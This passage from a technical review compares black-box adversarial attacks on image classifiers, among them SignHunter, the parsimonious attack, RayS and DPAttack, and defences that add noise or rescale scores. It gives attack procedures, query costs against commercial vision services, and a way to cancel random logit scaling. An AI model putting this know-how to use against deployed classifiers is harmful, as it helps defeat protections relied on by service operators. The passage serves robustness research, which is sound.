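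There is good evidence that the settings were at fault. In Moon and colleagues' test, Bandits succeeded on 38.6% of images against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with ε at 8/255. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked an undefended network with ε at 12/255, which should have been much easier, but Bandits succeeded on only 5%. Their smaller query budget cannot explain this, since half of the successes in Moon and colleagues' test took at most 459 queries.

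Their own L2 results also support this. A change of length 127 spread over 3,072 values averages at most about 2.3 per value, so unless it is unusually concentrated, it fits easily inside a box that allows changes of up to 12 per value. Yet Bandits succeeded on 61% of images under the L2 limit and on 5% in the box.

NES and ZO-signSGD probably also had poor settings on MNIST. Their successful attacks took 235 and 157 queries on average, yet 63% of their attacks used all 10,000 queries and failed. The low averages suggest that the attacks either succeeded quickly or stalled, since slow attacks should have produced many successes after thousands of queries. Adversarial images did exist, because SignHunter found one for essentially every image.

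Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had started from the published settings and found that the rivals performed poorly, which they put down to differences in software, models or the scaling of inputs. They then tuned the rivals on the artificial test whose best image is uniformly grey. Its loss is

$$L(x)=-\sum_i (x_i-x^*)^2,$$

where x* is the midpoint of the pixel range. They used 25 images for each dataset and limit, with 1,000 queries per image.

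This function is a poor substitute for a neural network. They note that its best value always lies on the boundary of the allowed region. Each pixel value has its own best direction, which stays the same until the value reaches mid-grey, so the settings are never tested on gradient signs that change along the way. The loss is also much larger in magnitude. On ImageNet, evenly spread pixel values would give a loss of about −22,000, while a cross-entropy loss is usually a single- or double-digit number, so a learning rate that suits one may not suit the other.

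Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly were reassured that the tuned attacks ranked as in earlier papers, with Bandits ahead of NES and ZO-signSGD on the artificial loss. That ranking did not carry over to the real MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with the L-infinity limit, where Bandits came last. For CIFAR-10, this tuning led to a finite-difference probe ten times smaller and a learning rate 1,000 times smaller than those Moon and colleagues chose by grid search. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly do not explain the 95% failure rate, though they invite others to submit better-tuned versions of the rival attacks.

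The ImageNet baselines are much more trustworthy. Three groups measured NES and Bandits on Inception v3 with ε at 0.05 and 10,000 queries:

| Reported by | NES: failures; mean queries | Bandits: failures; mean queries | Bandits, mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 22.2%; 1,735 | 4.6%; 1,117 | 1,526 |
| Moon and colleagues | 19.7%; 1,660 | 5.1%; 1,030 | 1,487 |
| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | 26%; 1,536 | 7%; 1,010 | 1,639 |

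When each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the results for Bandits differ by no more than about 10%. Under the L2 limit, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's version of Bandits had a failure rate of 11% and used 1,636 queries, better than the 15.5% and 1,858 its inventors had reported.

This agreement is surprising, because Ilyas and colleagues set the L-infinity learning rate to 100 and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set it to 0.0001. One possible reason is that the image moves along the signs of Bandits' running estimate, and as long as the estimate's entries are small, multiplying every correction by the same constant doesn't change those signs. Whatever the reason, poor tuning does not explain SignHunter's advantage over Bandits on ImageNet under the L-infinity limit. SignHunter's 767 queries are 48% fewer than even the best of the three Bandits results.

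### Why 579 does not beat 722

On these figures, SignHunter seems to need 20% fewer queries than the parsimonious attack. But Moon and colleagues tested the parsimonious attack on 10,000 images, and it failed on 1.5% of them, while Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested SignHunter on 1,000 other images, and it failed on 2%. Counting the queries spent on failed images narrows the gap to 11%, with an average of 767 queries for SignHunter and 861 for the parsimonious attack. Both papers plot the distribution of query counts over images, but neither gives a margin of error for its averages. The parsimonious attack's mean query count is three times its median, so a small share of difficult images has a large effect on the average.

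The two papers may also differ in which images they counted. Moon and colleagues attacked only images that the network initially classified correctly. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report failures over 1,000 images but don't say whether they had removed those already misclassified. In their noisy FGSM experiment, the network misclassified 208 of 1,000 ImageNet images before any attack. If SignHunter's average counted a similar number as successes with zero queries, its mean over the remaining successes would be about 734, slightly above the parsimonious attack's 722. The two papers' Bandits results match closely, which suggests that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly did exclude such images, but the papers used different settings for Bandits, so the match isn't conclusive.

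Comparing each attack with Bandits doesn't produce a reliable ranking either. When failed attacks are counted, SignHunter used 53% fewer queries than Bandits, and the parsimonious attack used 42% fewer. But Bandits used 10% more queries in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's test of SignHunter than in the test of the parsimonious attack, which could reflect harder images or worse settings. Ranking the two attacks requires running both on the same images against the same network, as later papers did.

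## Later attacks and the source of the savings

The parsimonious attack and SignHunter both submit vertices, flip groups of pixel values together, and keep the flips that help. Because they share all three features, their 2019 results can't show which one saves queries. Several later attacks drop or change one feature at a time, and their results suggest that grouping pixels and building on earlier queries matter much more than staying on vertices.

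### Vertices against the whole box

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, used evolution strategies to search the whole L-infinity ball and, separately, only its vertices. These strategies draw random candidates, query the model on them, and shift the next draws towards the ones that did best. They also divided the image into a grid of tiles, as Bandits does, with 30 or 50 tiles, apparently per side.

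To search the whole box, the attacker gives each tile an unrestricted number τ and changes the tile by ε tanh(τ), which lies between −ε and ε. To search the vertices, the attacker gives each tile two numbers a and b, raises the tile by ε with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), and otherwise lowers it by ε. The evolution strategy then searches for good values of a and b.

The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with 50 tiles. Both versions use diagonal CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts a separate step size for each coordinate. The last column counts each failure as the full budget of 10,000 queries.

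| ε | Search space | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Whole box | 98.7% | 623 | 191 | 745 |
| 0.05 | Vertices | 97.4% | 485 | 38 | 732 |
| 0.03 | Whole box | 96.5% | 971 | 429 | 1,287 |
| 0.03 | Vertices | 94.1% | 799 | 293 | 1,342 |
| 0.01 | Whole box | 79.2% | 1,958 | 1,175 | 3,631 |
| 0.01 | Vertices | 71.3% | 1,188 | 849 | 3,717 |

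The vertex search needs fewer queries when it succeeds, but it fails more often. When failures are included, the two versions' query counts differ by at most 5% at every ε. On two other ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, the vertex search used 41% to 81% more queries by this measure, depending on the network and the grid.

Vertices help at the start of an attack. With 30 tiles on Inception v3, the vertex search had a median of 20 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images, so it fooled about 49% of all images within 20 queries. Purely random draws from the whole box fooled only 38% within 10,000 queries. The usual rule for CMA-ES gives a first batch of 25 to 30 candidates, so the vertex search had probably learned nothing yet when it fooled most of those images. Its draws were stronger because a random vertex moves every tile by the full ε, while ε tanh(τ) with a standard normal τ moves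 each tile by about 0.55ε on average.

Large moves also did better in another of their comparisons. The (1+1) evolution strategy keeps one candidate, adds random noise to it, and accepts the result if it is no worse. With 50 tiles, it fooled the classifier on 92.8% of images using normally distributed noise and 97.3% using Cauchy noise, which occasionally makes very large jumps. A large jump in τ pushes tanh(τ) close to −1 or 1, so the whole-box search can drift towards vertices by itself.

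In targeted attacks, the vertex version of diagonal CMA-ES succeeded on only 64.2% of images, against 94.0% for the whole-box version. The restriction to vertices can't explain this gap by itself, since the parsimonious attack also submits only vertices and succeeded on every image in the same test. The parsimonious attack can split its blocks as finely as needed, whereas the tiles in CMA-ES stay the same size throughout. The vertex version of CMA-ES also adjusts twice as many numbers and evaluates each setting using a random draw, which adds noise.

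The best whole-box search, CMA-ES with a full covariance matrix, succeeded in 99.2% of untargeted attacks with 50 tiles, compared with 98.4% for the parsimonious attack. Successful attacks averaged 630 queries with CMA-ES and 702 with the parsimonious attack. Including failures, the averages were 705 and 851. In targeted attacks both succeeded on every image, and CMA-ES used 7% fewer queries. An attacker can therefore match the parsimonious attack without staying on vertices, although CMA-ES takes much more computing time between queries.

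### A search with no memory

Comparing the random draws from the whole box with diagonal CMA-ES also shows how much an attacker gains by building on earlier queries. Both methods used the same tiles and range of changes, but each random draw was independent of earlier results. With 30 tiles, random draws succeeded on 37.9% of images and diagonal CMA-ES on 97.2%. Including failed attacks, random draws used about 6,400 queries per image, eight times as many as CMA-ES.

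When random draws succeeded, they usually did so quickly, with a median of six queries. Further draws helped little. This fits Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's argument that an attack should build each query on the one before.

An attack that builds on earlier queries can still fail if each step is too small. Powell's method, a standard optimiser that works along one direction at a time, fooled only 14.4% of images with 30 tiles and 7.3% with 50. Meunier and colleagues explain that its initial phase needs queries in proportion to the number of coordinates, and that it varies the image less than random draws. The parsimonious attack and SignHunter avoid this problem by starting with only a few large groups.

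### Why groups make random guesses useful

A rough calculation shows why grouping matters. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random vector of 3,072 signs has a cosine of at least 0.1 with a given gradient about once in 67 million draws. If the attacker instead draws one sign for each of 192 blocks, about one draw in 12 reaches that cosine with the gradient summed within each block. However, gradient entries of opposite sign cancel within a block.

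Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern of tiles, each raised or lowered by 0.05, often fools an ImageNet network. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks and at every ε they tried. On VGG16, their vertex search with 30 tiles needed a median of two queries, so it fooled the network on about half of the images before query results could guide the search.

Coarser tiles save queries but limit which perturbations the attack can produce. Going from 30 tiles to 50 raised the average query count of the whole-box version of diagonal CMA-ES from 533 to 623, and its success rate from 97.2% to 98.7%. The parsimonious attack and SignHunter don't need a tile size fixed in advance, because they move on to smaller groups when the large ones stop helping.

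The usual explanation for grouping is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. But *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the largest 2% of gradient entries, runs with the same sign are only about one pixel long in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers. The entries that matter most individually therefore don't come in large blocks of one sign, so much of their effect must cancel within a group.

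Their other measurements suggest why blocks work anyway. They added noise to one spatial frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the rise in the loss. The networks were generally most sensitive to low frequencies, which correspond to broad patterns rather than fine detail. Large blocks contain mostly low frequencies, so they can raise the loss a good deal even when many of their individual signs are wrong.

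### GreedyPixel: one pixel at a time

GreedyPixel, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, tries only plus and minus ε and keeps its earlier progress, but it decides each pixel separately instead of grouping pixels. To choose the order, the attacker computes the gradient of a surrogate, or substitute, model, adds up the absolute values for each pixel's three colours, and sorts the pixels from the largest total to the smallest.

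He then works through the pixels in that order. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value can go up or down, so there are eight combinations. He queries the target on all eight and keeps the best one if it lowers the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. Pixels he hasn't reached yet keep their original values, so the image becomes a vertex only if the attack reaches every pixel.

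Testing all eight combinations guarantees the best choice for that pixel given the rest of the image, but it takes eight queries, while choosing the three signs one flip at a time would take only about three. Testing all eight at every pixel takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph.

With ε at 4/255, GreedyPixel succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and averaged 1,997 queries, enough to test about 250 of the 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet images attacked through ResNet-50, the success rate depended heavily on the budget:

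| Query budget | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| 50,000 | 89.2% | 19,598 |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 21,816 |
| 400,000 | 99.9% | 23,003 |

These means appear to count each failure as the full budget, because the rows are inconsistent with each other otherwise.

When Meunier and colleagues ran the parsimonious attack with ε at 0.01, it fooled Inception v3 on 80.3% of images within 10,000 queries. GreedyPixel fooled ResNet-50 on only 60.0%, despite a larger ε, twice the query budget and help from a surrogate model. ResNet-50 was the easier of the two networks to fool in Meunier and colleagues' tests, so the difference in networks probably doesn't explain the gap.

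The surrogate's order helped only a little. GreedyPixel averaged 2,220 queries on CIFAR-10 with a random order and 1,997 with the surrogate's order. On ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, its success rate was 54.9% with a random order and 60.0% with the best surrogate. Even when Wang and colleagues used the target's own gradient to set the order, the attack succeeded on only 86.1% of images and averaged 7,826 queries. So on large images, knowing which pixels matter most does not make up for having to set them individually.

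GreedyPixel instead has the advantage of changing few pixels. In a study with 30 participants, Wang and colleagues counted 47 of its 50 CIFAR-10 images as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 8 of 50 for a rival black-box attack. An attacker who cares more about hiding the changes than about saving queries might prefer it.

### SignHunter against random squares

*Square Attack* (2019) also changes pixels in groups, but each group is a square patch at a random position. At each step, the attack keeps the overall change close to the maximum allowed. In untargeted attacks on several ImageNet networks, it used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter.

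An efficient search therefore doesn't need SignHunter's fixed order of halves and quarters. The result also fits the earlier calculation that compact squares should lose less to cancellation than SignHunter's long strips. But the two attacks also use different losses, as well as groups of different shape and order. SignHunter raises the cross-entropy loss, while Square Attack uses a loss based on the gap between the scores of the true label and the highest-scoring other label.

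Meunier and colleagues' results suggest how much the loss matters. When they switched from cross-entropy to a similar gap between probabilities, their whole-box attacks used 9% to 32% fewer queries and succeeded slightly more often, but their vertex attacks used slightly more queries. SignHunter and Square Attack differ by 44% to 67%, so the loss probably explains only part of the difference.

In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) ran both attacks with a budget of 40,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. A network with ordinary adversarial training still classified 50.9% of images correctly after SignHunter and 52.7% after Square Attack. A second network classified 56.1% correctly after either attack. On these two networks, the attacks fool about the same number of images when the budget is large, which suggests that Square Attack's advantage is mainly speed. On a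 third network, accuracy was 67.3% after SignHunter and 55.3% after Square Attack, a gap that Chen and Gu attribute to the different losses.

Of the two original attacks, Meunier and colleagues tested only the parsimonious attack and Chen and Gu tested only SignHunter, so neither set of tests ranks the two.

*Accelerated Sign Hunter* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) builds directly on SignHunter, adding a strategy for pruning branches of the search and a stabilised version of its hierarchy. Pruning is a natural way to try to save queries, because about half of SignHunter's queries would be redundant if the loss were linear.

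### RayS: searching with labels alone

Moon and colleagues left aside the setting in which an attacker sees only labels. Such an attacker can't compare two images by their loss, because both get the right label until the attack succeeds.

Chen and Gu made sign flipping work here by measuring distance instead of loss. For a sign vector d, let g(d) be the smallest r at which the model mislabels x + rd. They scale d to unit length, which only changes the units of r. The attacker looks for the sign vector with the smallest g(d) and succeeds once g(d) is at most ε.

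If the logits are linear, this search is the same as SignHunter's. Suppose the true label leads by 0.6 and the lead falls at rate d·g along the sign vector d, where g is the gradient. The distance to the boundary is then 0.6/(d·g), so the sign vector with the largest directional derivative has the shortest distance. In the earlier example, with gradient (2, 1, 1, 2, −1, −2, −2, 1), the all-plus vector has a derivative of 2 and reaches the boundary at 0.3. Flipping the second half raises the derivative to 10 and shortens the distance to 0.06. Flipping the last sign back shortens it to 0.05.

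RayS runs as follows:

1. Start with all plus signs and no known distance.
2. Flip the signs in one block. The first block is the whole image, followed by halves, quarters and so on.
3. Query the new sign vector at the best distance found so far. If the label is still right, undo the flip and go on to the next block.
4. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find the shorter distance. Query the midpoint of the interval, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat.
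5. Keep the flip and the new distance, and go on to the next block.

When no distance is known yet, step 3 uses the far end of the pixel range. Every sign is minus at that point, so the first query is an all-black image.

Step 3, which Chen and Gu call the fast check, saves the most queries. Narrowing an interval of 0.5 to 0.001 takes nine queries, but rejecting a flip that doesn't help takes only one. The check assumes that if the network labels an image correctly at the best distance so far, it also does so at every shorter distance. If the network mislabeled only a short stretch nearer to the original, RayS would miss it.

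Chen and Gu tested RayS on 1,000 correctly classified images for each model, with a budget of 10,000 queries:

| Model | ε | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.3 | 100.0% | 107 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.031 | 99.8% | 793 | 344 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 574 | 296 |
| Inception v3 | 0.05 | 98.9% | 748 | 370 |

None of the three earlier label-only attacks tested on Inception v3 fooled more than 39.9% of images. These attacks estimate gradients and were designed mainly for limits on Euclidean distance.

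RayS also comes close in query count to the 2019 attacks that use scores. With failures counted as 10,000 queries, it used about 850 queries per image on Inception v3, against 861 for the parsimonious attack and 767 for SignHunter. The three tests used different images, so the small differences mean little. But the similar counts suggest that, for untargeted attacks on large photographs, detailed scores contribute less to the savings than the grouped search over signs does. Scores seem to help much more on MNIST, where SignHunter needed about 11 queries and RayS 107, though on different networks.

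Chen and Gu offer a reason why losing the scores might not hurt much. Cross-entropy depends only on the true label's probability, whereas the distance to the boundary also depends on how strong the leading rival is.

### Random sign flips in a shrinking box

A separate group, Chen and co-authors, published the random sign flip attack in 2020. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes it as alternating between two operations that need only labels. The attacker starts with a change that already fools the model but is larger than ε allows, and then repeats these steps:

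1. Reduce the limit slightly and clip every pixel change that exceeds it.
2. Choose a small number of pixel values at random and reverse the signs of their changes.
3. Keep a new image only if the model still gives the wrong label.

Suppose three pixel values have changed by 0.30, −0.12 and 0.25. Reducing the limit to 0.20 gives 0.20, −0.12 and 0.20, and reducing it to 0.10 gives 0.10, −0.10 and 0.10. Flipping the sign of a change doesn't affect its size, so more values end up exactly at the limit as it shrinks. The image therefore approaches a vertex of the smaller box, even though the attacker never restricts the search to vertices.

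Clipping alone always preserves the original signs, so it would stop working as soon as those signs could no longer fool the model within the smaller box. The random flips prevent this by changing some of the signs.

*RobustBlack* reports that the attack greatly outperformed earlier label-only attacks under the L-infinity limit, but notes that it depends on a good starting image and that random flips may be less efficient than a more directed search. This is to be expected, because when 60% of the signs are already right, 60% of randomly chosen flips turn a right sign into a wrong one. The attack also can't correct many signs at once by flipping large blocks, as RayS does. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) also attributes large improvements to random sign flips, and says that RayS reduces the number of queries by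 making the search discrete.

### Cheaper comparisons and better groups

RayS uses much of its query budget for binary searches. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the exact distance with an approximate one. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, the attacker flips two neighbouring blocks separately and queries both results at the current distance. If neither fools the model, he keeps the old signs. If only one does, he adopts it. If both do, he reduces the distance in steps until one fails, and keeps the other. He only needs to know which candidate is better, so he never has to locate the boundary precisely.

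Liu and colleagues' DPAttack goes further by changing both the starting signs and the groups of signs it flips. It cuts the original image into small squares and measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies between them. It then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and uses the noise's signs as the starting signs. These steps require no queries. The starting signs form patches of equal sign, and DPAttack builds its groups from these patches instead of dividing the list of pixel values into equal parts.

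They compared the attacks on 200 ImageNet images for ResNet-50, with ε at 0.05:

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

With only 200 images, a gap of four percentage points could be due to chance, but the differences at 100 queries are too large for that. ADBA uses the same blocks as RayS, so its lead comes mostly from needing fewer queries to compare directions.

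A further test separates the starting signs from the groups. Liu and colleagues attacked a vision transformer with 500 queries and combined several starting patterns with either ADBA's fixed halving or DPAttack's groups:

| Starting pattern | Fixed halving | Groups that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| All plus | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Frequency-based noise | 75.5% | 85.5% |

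The first column confirms that a random start is a poor choice for SignHunter's kind of search. The all-plus start did much better, even though it is a bad direction on its own. On ResNet-50, the average Euclidean distance to the boundary was 115 along ADBA's all-plus vector, 49 along Gaussian noise and 29 along the frequency-based pattern. The search depends on how much the first large flips can improve the starting pattern.

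The frequency-based pattern starts much closer to the boundary, but with fixed halving it did no better than the all-plus start. It did better only when the groups of signs flipped together followed its patches. Fixed blocks cut across the patches and mix their signs, so flipping a block improves some parts of the pattern and damages others.

DPAttack also did well on commercial services. On Google Cloud Vision, with ε at 0.05, it succeeded on all tested images with an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, 19 queries would cost less than five cents.

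### Where the two original attacks stand

These recent tests include neither original attack. Wang and colleagues list the parsimonious attack as work related to GreedyPixel but do not run it, SignHunter, or Square Attack. Liu and colleagues test only attacks that use labels, though they credit SignHunter with inspiring them to search for the gradient's signs.

Both attacks are probably now behind the best methods for untargeted attacks under the L-infinity limit. Square Attack needed far fewer queries than SignHunter, and Meunier and colleagues' CMA-ES outperformed the parsimonious attack. DPAttack, which sees only labels, averaged 180 queries on ResNet-50 with a budget of 5,000. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original attacks' 722 and 579 queries on Inception v3, because query counts depend on the network. CMA-ES with 50 tiles, for example, needed 630 queries on Inception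 v3 but only 270 on ResNet-50.

The results for targeted attacks are less conclusive. CMA-ES had only a 7% advantage over the parsimonious attack in the targeted setting, and Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack only on untargeted attacks. The field also has not settled on sign flipping alone. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, Duwe (2026) uses CMA-ES as the basis for a label-only attack, with a selective query method that allows 80% more rounds of optimisation within the same budget.

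## Attacks on hardened models

The query counts so far come mostly from undefended networks, apart from Moon and colleagues' test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In 2019, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran SignHunter against three hardened models. It came close to white-box PGD on two of them and broke the third. Most later defenses alter the scores the network returns instead of the network itself, which weakens both attacks much more.

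### Two public challenges and a model trained against transfer

Two public challenges invited attacks on networks that their developers had trained on adversarial examples. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly treated both networks as black boxes, used 10,000 test images for each, and allowed 5,000 queries per image. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
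|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| Best rival black-box entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| White-box PGD with restarts | 89.71% | 45.71% |
| Strongest white-box attack as of February 2019 | 88.56% | 44.71% |

The rival black-box attacks relied on transfer and made no queries to the target, so SignHunter's lead of 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 mostly reflects its access to the target's scores. Its more impressive result was coming within two points of PGD on both datasets without using gradients. Its successful attacks took an average of 233 queries on MNIST and 569 on CIFAR-10, where the query budget was too small for one full pass of the search.

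The third model was an Inception v3 network hardened by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images transferred from other networks to the training set. With ε at 0.0625, the strongest transferred attack produced an error rate of 33.4%. SignHunter reached 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000. During the first 20 queries, the chunks whose signs it flipped each covered at least a sixteenth of the image.

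The two tests used different samples of images, and the error rate without any attack was 24.2% in the earlier test and 26.73% in SignHunter's. Even so, 20 queries raised the error rate by about 14 points, while the transferred attack raised it by only 9. If the images misclassified at the start stayed misclassified, 1,000 queries caused errors on 87% of the images the model had classified correctly.

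A transferred attack can fail because the L-infinity ball contains no adversarial image or because the target's gradient no longer resembles the substitute's. Training on transferred images can change the gradient without removing the adversarial images, and SignHunter's result suggests that this happened here. Resistance to transferred attacks shows only that attackers can't guess a defence's weak directions without querying the model. They may still be able to measure those directions with a few hundred queries.

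### When noise decides the flip

Both the parsimonious attack and SignHunter decide every flip by comparing two loss values. If a defender can reverse the comparison, the attacker undoes good flips and keeps bad ones.

Suppose the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every pixel value before classifying. Take ε = 0.05, an image at Inception v3's resolution, and a gradient whose entries all have size 0.001, with 60% of the entries in each block sharing a sign. Under the linear approximation, the noise shifts each loss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02 × 0.001 × √268,203, or about 0.010. The difference between two losses then has a standard deviation of about 0.015. For the blocks of the parsimonious attack, this gives:

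| Block width in pixels | Pixel values | Change in loss from a flip | Chance that noise reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1,400 | 0.028 | 3% |
| 19 | 350 | 0.007 | 32% |
| 9 | 87 | 0.0017 | 45% |

The noise is half as large as the effect of flipping a coarse block, but twice as large as the effect of flipping a block one level down. At the third level, the attacker's decisions are nearly random. He can query the same image repeatedly and average the answers, but each split reduces the effect to a quarter, so he needs sixteen times as many answers for the same reliability. At the third level, he would need 256 answers per image to match the reliability of a single answer at the first.

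SignHunter has a further problem because it stores the best loss seen so far. If noise made the stored loss 0.02 too high, a flip with a true gain of 0.007 would exceed it only about one time in ten. The attacker could query the kept image again before each flip, but this would double the number of queries. In the parsimonious attack, noise can make a useful block's marginal gain appear negative, and the attacker then usually doesn't test that block again until after splitting it.

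Rounding the true label's score can make two images tie, but it can't reverse their order. SignHunter keeps a flip when the loss is equal, so it accepts fine-grained flips that hurt the attack along with those that help it. The parsimonious attack requires a positive gain, so it stops when flips only produce ties. Averaging repeated queries doesn't help either attack, since the same image always returns the same rounded score.

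### Noise added to the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that adding small random noise to the input neutralised most of the eight query attacks they tried. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that such results overstate the protection from small noise, because an attacker can use a larger probe. When they set the probe size of NES to 0.01, the same as the noise, the attack succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images. The two vertex attacks cannot enlarge their probes, because their sign flips already span the full width of the L-infinity ball.

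Qin and colleagues also prove a bound on reversed decisions. If the objective changes by h between two images, the probability that noise of size ν reverses the comparison is at most

$$\frac{2L\nu\sqrt{n}}{|h|},$$

where L is the fastest rate at which the objective can change with Euclidean distance. Flipping k pixel values moves the image by 2ε√k, so |h| is at most 2εL√k and the bound is at least (ν/ε)√(n/k). With ν at 0.02 and ε at 0.05, that exceeds 1 for any block covering less than 16% of the image, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A defender would in any case want a lower bound on the attacker's mistakes, as Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, point out.

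The measurements say more. Qin and colleagues tested SignHunter, NES and an attack they call ECO. This is evidently the parsimonious attack, whose title contains the words "Efficient Combinatorial Optimization". They tuned the attacks to each defence, including how many answers to average. The noise was 0.02 alone and 0.05 in combination with adversarial training:

| Dataset and defence | Accuracy without attack | SignHunter fails | Parsimonious attack fails | NES fails |
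|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.6% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 93.6% | 22.6% | 68.8% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 89.5% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 87.4% | 73.7% | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet, none | 74.9% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, noise | 73.0% | 31.4% | 54.0% | 24.5% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.6% | 28.9% | 20.0% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet, both | 58.2% | 63.2% | 86.5% | 86.4% |

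The undefended rows compare SignHunter and the parsimonious attack directly, which the 2019 papers did not do. Neither attack is clearly ahead on an undefended network. On ImageNet, SignHunter averaged 264 queries per success and the parsimonious attack 348, but SignHunter failed on 3% of images, and the order would reverse if each failure used 10,000 queries. Those failures may come from the implementation. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) used the same set of ImageNet images and the same type of network, and its SignHunter fooled the network on every image with an average of 314 queries.

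Noise hurts the parsimonious attack much more than SignHunter, and averaging repeated outputs doesn't help it. In a separate ImageNet test with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten outputs per image lowered SignHunter's failure rate from 53.2% to 43.1% but raised that of the parsimonious attack from 66.6% to 69.2%. Lazy greedy search probably explains part of this, because with ten queries for each block in a mini-batch, the attack makes its first flip only after 640 queries.

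NES fails more often than either vertex attack on adversarially trained networks, but less often when noise is the only defense. A likely reason is that NES combines many noisy gradient estimates before each step and can reverse a bad step later, whereas the vertex attacks use each noisy comparison to set the signs of a whole block.

### Scaling the scores at random

Dashtbani and colleagues found the same reversal in 2026, and a larger one with their own defence, which multiplies all the logits by a random number m between 0.5 and 10, drawn anew for each query. This doesn't change the order of the labels or the accuracy, but it makes the probabilities change unpredictably between queries.

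Suppose the true label leads by 2 in logits and the defender multiplies that lead by a random m, drawn here as 0.6. The attacker sees a lead of 1.2 and stores it as the best result so far. A later flip that halves the true lead to 1 replaces it only if the new m is below 1.2, which happens about 7% of the time, so one low draw can stall the search.

The next table shows their results on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε at 0.05. The last two columns charge each failure the full budget of 10,000 queries:

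| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES succeeds | SignHunter succeeds | NES, queries over all images | SignHunter, queries over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 100% | 1,463 | 314 |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 2.1 points | 83.8% | 52.2% | 4,136 | 5,046 |
| Random scaling | 0 | 57.8% | 24.5% | 5,705 | 7,574 |

SignHunter needs less than a quarter as many queries as NES when the model returns exact scores, but more than NES when the scores are inexact. The savings reported in 2019 therefore depend on accurate scores.

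Random scaling makes the returned confidence less trustworthy. On CIFAR-10, it raised the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 2.7% to 4.0%. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. They had Square Attack average ten answers per image, which raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 40% to 55%.

An attacker can get around this defence without averaging, unless a large m rounds the smaller probabilities to zero. The logarithm of the ratio of two returned probabilities equals m times the difference between their logits, so dividing one such logarithm by another cancels m. With three or more labels, the attacker can minimise the true label's lead divided by the spread of all the logits. This quantity doesn't depend on m, and it reaches zero exactly where the label changes. Averaging therefore seems too weak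 a test of this defence.

### Scores that point the wrong way

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a deterministic defence, AAA, that divides the top label's logit lead into intervals of length 6 and reverses the trend inside each one. In the linear version, before a further adjustment for calibration, a true lead of 5 appears as 1 and a true lead of 4 appears as 2. When a flip lowers the true lead within an interval, the attacker sees the lead grow and undoes the flip. Such a flip looks like an improvement only if it lowers the true lead enough to cross into the next interval.

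They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with SignHunter at ε = 8/255 and recorded the remaining accuracy:

| Defence | No attack | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 41.1% | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.9% | 66.8% | 11.0% |
| Input noise | 91.1% | 61.0% | 47.8% | 6.3% |
| AAA, linear | 94.8% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 2.5% |

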